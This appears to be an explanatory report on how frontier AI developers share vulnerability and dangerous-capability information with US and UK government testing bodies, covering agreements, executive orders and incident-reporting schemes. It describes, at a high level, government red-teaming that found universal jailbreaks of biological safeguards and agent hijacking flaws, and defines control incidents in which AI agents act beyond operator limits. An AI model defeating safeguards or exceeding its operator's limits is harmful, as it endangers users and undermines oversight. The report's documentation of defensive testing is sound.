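# Information sharing between frontier AI developers and governments about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities

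## What do AI developers share with governments, and how does sharing differ from reporting?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, regularly learn things about their models that affect public safety. They may find that a model can give real help with a biological weapon, that certain prompts defeat its safeguards, that someone is trying to steal it, or that it has found a vulnerability in software that banks and hospitals run. Governments want this information because they defend networks, prepare for attacks and write the rules, and they have few ways to get it themselves. Companies share it mostly through voluntary arrangements with public bodies, and nearly all of these arrangements date from 2023 or later.

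The developer Anthropic held knowledge of this sort in the spring of 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement of 7 April, reports that its staff spent a few weeks using an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in widely used software. They found thousands that were unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The totals are Anthropic's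 own, though fixes now exist for these three examples.

Anthropic reported the three flaws to the maintainers of the affected code, who need the details to fix them. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it before a fix is in place. It also talked with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence. Officials need to know that a model with these capabilities exists and that other companies or countries may soon have one too.

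Officials would also want to learn about a model's capabilities before they are publicly announced, because the model may be able to find flaws in the government's own software. According to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, Senator Mark Warner said the National Security Agency (NSA) had confirmed that Mythos Preview identified flaws in nearly all classified systems within hours during a controlled exercise. Officials clarified that the model found the flaws but did not exploit them. This is a senator's account of a closed exercise, so its scale is hard to judge.

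Developers learn about a model's vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities before governments do because they have access to it first. They run it for weeks or months before release and employ red teams, testers who attack the model to find its weak points and worst uses. After release, they see how people use it, including attempts to get around its safeguards. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a paper with several contributors from Google DeepMind, describes the result as an information deficit between industry and government. It contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products. The paper argues that without something comparable, officials cannot assess a model's risks for themselves, and the rules they write suffer. For example,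 early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models at issue here. Public records did not fill the gap. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when the paper was written, but it covered tangible harms from deployed systems and left out vulnerabilities, near misses and anticipated risks.

### Four kinds of information

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that frontier developers fund, has the most developed scheme for classifying this information. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. The FMF's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) lists three categories that the agreement covers: vulnerabilities in models, threats to models, and capabilities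 of concern. The list does not include a fourth category, flaws that models find in other people's software, which Mythos Preview made urgent.

| Kind of information | What it is | Examples | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vulnerability | A flaw in a model or its safeguards that lets someone misuse, manipulate or steal it | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), poisoned training data | The developer, other developers with similar models, government testers |
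| Threat to a model | A person, group or method aimed at gaining unauthorised access to a model or manipulating it | A likely attacker, a route of attack, technical traces of an intrusion | Developers' security teams, cyber and intelligence agencies |
| Capability of concern | Something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, autonomous action | Developers, and government specialists in the field concerned |
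| Software vulnerability | A flaw in ordinary software, including one that a model has found in somebody else's code | The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD | The maintainer first, then everyone who runs the software |

The word "vulnerability" has two senses, and official texts switch between them. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's main order on AI, defined red-teaming as a search for "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and later asked companies for test results on their models' "discovery of software vulnerabilities". The first phrase refers to flaws in the model itself, while the second refers to a capability of concern, the model's ability to find flaws in other people's software.

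Jailbreaks and software flaws need to be reported to different people. A jailbreak matters to the company whose model it defeats, and possibly to its competitors, since the same trick may work on their models, but it doesn't matter to the maintainers of OpenBSD. A software flaw should go to whoever can fix it, and until it is fixed, each additional person who knows the details increases the risk of a leak. Software flaws are also more numerous. Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026 that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and that progress was now limited by the work of verifying, disclosing and patching them. A government can learn in one meeting that a model is good at hacking, but handling ten thousand separate bugs requires a system for sorting them and sending each to the right place.

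Kolt and colleagues suggested that different public bodies should receive different information, with cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies each receiving what falls within their own fields. They said any recipient needs the ability to keep the information secret, the technical skill to understand it, the authority and resources to respond, and independence.

### The organisations involved

In the United States, developers deal mainly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and has since been renamed again. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the new name and describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government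 for testing and joint research on commercial systems. The new wording follows an order of 29 September 2026, covered in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, that changed the terms federal agencies use but not the technologies they refer to. It is now doubtful whether the centre meets the test of independence that Kolt and colleagues set. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said in November that the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, that it had no permanent leader and that it had stopped publishing its research.

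The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, and receives reports of cyber incidents. Outside government, firms in one sector, such as banking or electricity, exchange threat information through member organisations called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which are much older than frontier AI.

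### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. Kolt and colleagues, for instance, use "reporting" for almost any disclosure of safety information to governments, other developers or outside experts. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the three terms along four dimensions.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
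|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several ways, among all participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and affected parties |

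On this account, sharing with a government might mean that a developer briefs an agency on a new capability or early red-team findings, and the two decide together what is useful. Reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred, and the duty to do so usually comes from law. Response is the work of stopping the damage and recovering from it. The developer's technical, legal and security staff lead the response, and government agencies join in serious cases.

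Sharing differs from reporting more in what triggers it than in whether it is voluntary. The FMF accepts that companies may also report to authorities voluntarily, but reporting responds to an incident, which sharing does not require. Anthropic's talks with officials about Mythos Preview were sharing in the full sense, because no attacker had used the model and no system had failed. A law that required notice of incidents, however strict, would not have covered the discovery of the model's capabilities.

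Precursor events are near misses, anomalies and early signs that fall between routine knowledge and a reportable incident. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues in a brief that voluntary channels handle these events better, and that a broad reporting duty would discourage companies from raising them at all. It also warns that companies would limit what they share if joining a sharing forum exposed them to a reporting obligation. The reasoning is plausible, but the FMF's members are the companies that would bear such duties, and the brief offers no data on how firms behave under either arrangement. In slides for a NIST workshop two days after the brief, the FMF stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

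US agencies have since adopted part of this distinction. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train or evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives their two central definitions. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A control near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both if an agent acting without instructions breaks into another company's network.

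Under the practices, a developer should first make whatever reports the law requires, including those to CISA and the police, and then voluntarily share details of the incident or near miss with CAISI and an AI security centre at the NSA. The voluntary account should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, which a standard notice about a compromised system might leave out. NIST still plans to examine what AI-specific sharing and reporting require, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

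### From the 2023 commitments to January 2025

The present arrangements go back to 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The second of the eight commitments in the full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards.

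The commitment was less specific than its heading suggested. The companies agreed to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, which could also be used to exchange information, and to engage with governments "as appropriate". The text did not name an agency to receive information, set a deadline or specify what a company should hand over. Under the fourth commitment, companies would offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who disclose weaknesses in AI systems. Under the sixth, they would publish reports on major new models, including tests for dangerous capabilities, but only as far as they could do so responsibly, which left the most sensitive results with no defined recipient.

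Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

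Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made some information sharing compulsory. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, it told the Commerce Department to require information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The White House defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition.

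Companies had to provide three sets of facts "on an ongoing basis":

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, with the measures taken in response. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, these had to include any tests of help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

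Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report them. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in about eleven and a half days.

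This duty does not fit neatly into the FMF's later scheme. Like incident reporting, it was compulsory and one-way, but it was continuous and did not depend on an incident, which was its main advantage for capabilities of concern. A company with test results like Anthropic's of 2026 would have had to give them to the Commerce Department if its model passed the threshold. The order did not require companies to report the software flaws themselves, so the government would have learned that a model could find flaws in operating systems, but not where they were.

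Britain instead relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. Some developers had already promised its government "early or priority access to models" for safety research, as Kolt and colleagues note, and ministers had asked leading companies for details of their safety practices and published them. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where it launched the body that is now UK AISI. Access to a model lets officials test it themselves, so they depend less on the developer's account of it.

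President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The federal government again relied largely on what developers agreed to tell it about dangerous capabilities. US states and the EU have since introduced their own reporting laws.

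## How do the voluntary agreements with government testing bodies work?

The federal government continued testing frontier models after the revocation of Executive Order 14110 because it also had access to them through voluntary agreements. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. UK AISI has similar arrangements with developers. Each is a bilateral channel between one developer and one government body. The developer lets officials test a model, the officials tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to fix.

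Much of the information shared under these agreements goes from the government to the company. The company learns about flaws its own staff missed, and officials learn what a model can do, sometimes before the public knows it exists.

### From the agreement to the repair

The 2024 memoranda gave CAISI access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after public release. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), officials planned to send the companies feedback on safety improvements and to work with their British counterparts on recommendations. The memoranda also covered joint research on measuring capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks (ANSI, 2024).

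After signing, the two sides have to settle which version of a model the testers will get. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a question about pathogens, so the tester learns little about whether it could have answered. Officials want to know this because someone might steal the model or get round its safeguards. For tests of what a model can do, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of 5 May 2026. For tests of the safeguards themselves, the safeguards have to be on, and it helps if the testers know how they work.

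A July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an AI agent that operates a computer and visits websites for its user, shows the later steps. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI staff used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged in to.

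CAISI's testers at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. On further analysis, they found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day. The repair was probably quick partly because these were conventional software weaknesses, which engineers know how to patch, whereas a model's knowledge of biology can't be patched in a day.

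OpenAI does not mention CAISI retesting the product after the repair, but its work with UK AISI over the same summer included many retests.

### Repeated testing with UK AISI

From May 2025, UK AISI's staff tried to defeat the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological misuse. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work against a whole range of forbidden requests and not just one. OpenAI gave them much more than a customer can see:

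- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public;
- versions of its models with some protections removed;
- its internal guidance on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models it uses to monitor conversations for safety problems;
- test conditions with selected protections and account bans switched off, so that the testers could examine one part of the system at a time.

The teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again. When a result needed further testing, OpenAI built special configurations for it. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in total. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering changes to the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the programs that sort conversations into harmless and suspicious ones. It also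 corrected settings that had let harmful material pass without triggering moderation.

OpenAI did not publish a severity rating or repair time for each report, but it relayed UK AISI's view that the full system became substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who tried.

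UK AISI may not deserve all the credit for this improvement. OpenAI also ran other tests of its biological safeguards, totaling more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, and used other outside partners. UK AISI had information and conditions that a real attacker would lack, so some of the flaws it found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover. That is a good reason to give testers such access, but it makes the number of reports a poor measure of how exposed the public was.

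Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day as OpenAI's account, describes a similar relationship. The collaboration began with consultations and became an ongoing partnership in which both government bodies could test Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. Testing before a model is finished gives the company more time to act on what the testers find.

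Both governments confirmed the collaboration, but the figures come from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that CAISI worked with both companies to identify security issues, and refers readers to the companies' own posts for the improvements. The AI Security Institute referred its readers to the same posts. A company is unlikely to lie about a repair that two governments know about, but it can choose which exchanges to describe, and it has reason to favor the successful ones.

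### What the public knows of the US terms

The Trump administration kept the agreements it inherited. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he criticised the use of national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". But the centre's work stayed much the same, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* observed, and it still made voluntary agreements and evaluated models.

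On 5 May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI policy programme. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. CAISI therefore had agreements with five developers. NIST's announcement did not mention Amazon or Meta, the other two members of the Frontier Model Forum.

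By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that developers had not yet released. That is about two a month, counting from the first agreements. NIST did not break the total down by developer or say how many evaluations took place before release. It also did not say how often a result led a company to change something, so the total is better evidence of how much testing CAISI did than of how much the testing influenced companies.

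NIST summarised the agreements without reproducing them. The announcement is informative about access and says almost nothing about what happens to the information afterwards.

| Subject | What is known | What NIST's May 2026 announcement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | CAISI can test models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | How long before release, and whether a developer may withhold a particular model |
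| Testers | Experts from across government may take part, in classified settings if necessary | Which agencies have tested which models |
| Confidentiality | CAISI has tested unreleased models without naming them | Whom officials may tell about a finding, including regulators and rival developers |
| Intellectual property | No published terms | Who owns the test methods, tools and improvements that come out of joint work |
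| Publication | Developers have described findings after fixing them, and CAISI published assessments until 2026 | Whether a developer can review, delay or veto a government report |

The terms on confidentiality probably matter most for safety. For example, CAISI might find a jailbreak in one company's model that is likely to work on competitors' models. No public information shows whether CAISI may warn those competitors, or whether it would first need the company's consent. Developers will also want to know whether a flaw they helped officials find could be used in an enforcement case, which depends on legal protections outside the agreements.

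Government testers also need to protect their test questions, which lose much of their value if a developer can train a model on them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If the methods work, each side could contribute to a test without handing over all its information.

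### One contact, many agencies

CAISI is a small centre inside a standards agency, and it does not employ specialists in every danger that a model might pose. It draws on other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, an announcement of 20 November 2024, lists the founding members:

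- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office;
- ten national laboratories and their parent department, Energy;
- Homeland Security, with its cyber agency CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Its members develop tests together, carry out joint risk assessments and red-team models in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. They also contribute equipment and other resources. The agreements with developers allow evaluators from these agencies to take part in CAISI's tests, and the evaluators regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

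Developers benefit because one agreement and one point of contact can bring in many kinds of expertise. The arrangement is a practical version of the proposal by Kolt and colleagues that cyber and biosecurity agencies should each receive the information that falls within their field. The taskforce also means that more people may learn about an unreleased model. The public descriptions do not explain how CAISI decides which members see which results.

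### When the government holds the secret

In most of these exchanges, the developer starts out knowing more about its model than officials do, but for nuclear weapons the government holds the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous answer, and much of it is classified. A company's red team could get a model to describe a weapon component and still be unable to tell whether the description was accurate. In a statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), Anthropic said that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

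Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the two had been partners for more than a year by August 2025, and initially worked on how to use Anthropic's model Claude safely in top-secret environments. The partnership included red-teaming and then produced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors.

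FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how the NNSA and Anthropic divided the work. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators of nuclear risk, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier. They tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, which protected users' privacy. The NNSA then checked the classifier's results and helped refine it. In preliminary tests, it was right 96% of the time.

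This seems a sensible way to use secret knowledge. The company needs to know which conversations should cause concern, and officials can give it a list of indicators without explaining how to build a weapon. They can also mark an answer right or wrong without giving all their reasons. The company never has to hand over its users' conversations.

The 96% figure comes from a small set of invented prompts, though, and real users' prompts are more varied. FedScoop noted that the classifier could still flag conversations that were not attempts at misuse. Anthropic has deployed the classifier on Claude's traffic and reported that early data suggested it worked well there, but this is the company's assessment of its own product. Anthropic also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

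### Britain's access, and its limits

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, but according to ABC News its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year. The stated purposes of its work with developers are to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help the companies strengthen their systems. The OpenAI exchange served both, since testers learn how safeguards fail by attacking them repeatedly.

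Britain is at a disadvantage because the companies it most wants to work with are American. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior US official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before American partners received the models.

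Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of US organisations could have it. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. British officials played down the effect of the request and stressed that the two governments were working closely together.

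The American argument has some merit. If a model can find flaws in US government software, the government has reason to fix them before more people can use the model. But the request is a sharp change from 2024, when the US institute planned to work with the British one on feedback to developers. A delay also has a downside for the United States, because UK AISI is better funded than the US institute and has done some of the most thorough testing on record. A model it receives late or never may be released with flaws it would have found.

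### Can the arrangement bear the weight?

Critics of the US arrangement often point first to CAISI's limited size. AI experts call it underfinanced compared with similar bodies abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026. Its budget has to pay for both staff and the computing time needed to test large models extensively. Testers with few resources tend to depend on the company for explanations as well as access. A former federal official, speaking anonymously in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, said that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by AI companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. The official thought that agencies were now ready to test models on their own.

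A small team can find flaws that a rich company has missed, as happened with ChatGPT Agent. CAISI can also borrow experts and equipment through TRAINS, and developers can do some of the work, as OpenAI did when it built special test configurations for UK AISI. But borrowing works best for occasional, focused projects. CAISI now has agreements with five companies that release new models every few months, and agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Checking only an agent's final result can miss a serious mistake made along the way, and checking every step takes much longer.

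A second weakness is that the centre depends on decisions by the executive branch. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as part of the response to Executive Order 14110. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with that company. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Confidential exchanges rely on people who know and trust one another, and those relationships are hard to build when the leadership keeps changing.

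The compulsory reporting duty of 2023 ended on the first day of a new presidency, but the voluntary memoranda of 2024 survived, and the same administration later extended the arrangement to three more companies. The agreements may have lasted partly because they did not require any company to accept a finding or delay a release, which gave opponents of regulation less to object to.

The current system depends on developers' goodwill, which is the objection to it that I find hardest to answer. Developers decide whether to sign, and the public record does not show what happens if they later hold back a model. OpenAI replies that testing achieves more through continuing cooperation than through a single check before release. In the summer of 2025 it offered prototypes and weekly meetings, which supports this view, since a company handing over only what the law required would have had little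 reason to do so.

However, that cooperation concerned flaws that OpenAI wanted to fix. The company got expert testing and a safer product for its customers, and it could publish the result. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would put the company's interests in conflict with the government's, and the published results of 2025 include no such case. Those results are good evidence that voluntary channels work for repairable flaws, but much weaker evidence that a company would keep sharing information if that would probably delay its main product.

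Developers can also turn to private evaluators, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role that leaves for government testing. Part of the answer is that the NNSA and similar agencies hold classified knowledge that most private firms lack. Government testers also don't rely on developers for income, although they do rely on them for access.

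### The halt to publication

Until mid-2026, CAISI published assessments of models as well as sending findings to developers. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, administration officials told it in June to stop publishing them while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, the president's new order on early access to frontier models. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A later Associated Press story in ABC News supports this account, reporting that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped appearing.

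CAISI had already withdrawn its announcement of the May agreements at the White House's direction, according to the same people. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) noted that the announcement was missing from the Commerce Department's website by 21 May. Despite the withdrawal, CAISI was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies in June.

The halt therefore leaves the private exchange in place, at least formally. A developer can still give CAISI a model, and CAISI can still tell the developer about a flaw. But other developers can no longer learn from CAISI's public reports, and researchers cannot check its methods. Congress and the public have to rely more on what companies choose to say about their own models, and outsiders cannot tell whether those accounts are complete.

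A detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help attackers, and a finding about an unreleased model could expose a company's commercial plans. These concerns justify removing details or delaying a report until a fix is in place, but they don't easily justify stopping all publication, especially as CAISI had published assessments before. Analysts in the June report say CAISI is unlikely to resume sharing its findings with the public and other researchers if the security agencies gain more control.

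*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story of 12 October carried by CNA, reported a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, citing The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. Some observers think the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

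It could also change what developers are willing to share. A company that gives a technical agency a model without safeguards expects a list of flaws in return. If the same results also go to officials who can slow the model's release, the company has a reason to share later and explain less. OpenAI has publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and it has discussed with officials the importance of preserving the centre's power. That may reflect a belief in testing, but a company would also have an interest in keeping a technical body it knows well as its main contact in government.

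## What does the US early-access framework of 2026 add?

The CAISI agreements cover many kinds of danger, but the public cannot tell from them which models officials will see or how early. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second arrangement for models that are unusually good at hacking. Security agencies define which models count, and developers can let the government examine those models before their first outside partners get them.

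### What Section 3 provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme. The Treasury Secretary, the NSA and CISA led the work and had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

The scheme starts with a classified benchmark for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials use it to set a threshold, and a model that meets it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see the result for its own model.

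Developers then have three options:

- They can ask the government, while a model is still in development, whether it meets the threshold.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply to that access.
- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

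Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the 30-day period comes before release to other trusted partners, which may be much earlier than the public release that news reports often mention. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners without releasing it to the public. Under the new scheme, officials could have had it for up to a month before those partners did. Thirty days is a maximum, and a developer can go ahead sooner, even if the testers have not finished.

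A month is short for thorough testing; UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards ran from May to August 2025. But a month may be enough to learn whether a model can break into government systems and to start repairing them. If Senator Warner's account of Mythos Preview is right, finding the flaws takes hours, and officials would spend most of the month fixing them.

Developers and officials choose partners together, which is meant to give defenders a head start. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Developers would be unlikely to prioritise these organisations on their own. However, officials who help choose partners can also exclude a company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*,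 Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could allow an administration to punish companies it is in conflict with. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label.

Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked from a federal laboratory could not sue under the order. A separate confidentiality agreement might give the developer a claim.

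| | Reporting duty of 2023 | CAISI agreements | Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory until January 2025 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those above a computing threshold | Those that developers make available | Those that meet a classified cyber threshold |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and red-team results | Access before and after release | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
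| Main recipient | Commerce Department | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | "The Federal Government", with the NSA deciding which models qualify |

A threshold based on capability is better targeted than one based on computing power, because a model can become better at hacking without a larger training run. But someone has to test the model to find out whether it qualifies, and a developer that does not know the secret threshold has to ask.

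In other respects the scheme is narrower than earlier arrangements. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, and would be left to the CAISI agreements. Section 3 also includes no request for companies' own test results, unlike the 2023 order. Government testers may spend part of their month rediscovering what a company already knows, unless the company tells them.

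### The draft that Trump abandoned

The order was weaker than the version Trump was due to sign in May. According to Tom's Hardware, that draft would have given the government 90 days of access, three times as long as the signed order allows. An early, unsigned draft would also have made the review mandatory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off the May signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

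Ninety days would have allowed more rounds of testing and repair, but companies that release new models every few months would have had to hold a model back for most of the time between releases. Many would probably have refused under a voluntary scheme, so the shorter period makes sense. Dropping the mandatory version matters more, because the order gives the government no right to see a model if its developer refuses.

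### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that it was complete and said companies would discuss it at a meeting on 4 August, but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

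Even the leading developers had apparently not seen the final terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen details before the meeting. The Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, relaying an Axios report, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both accounts can be true if the companies saw the draft but not the finished document. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, it may have changed less in practice than the secrecy suggests.

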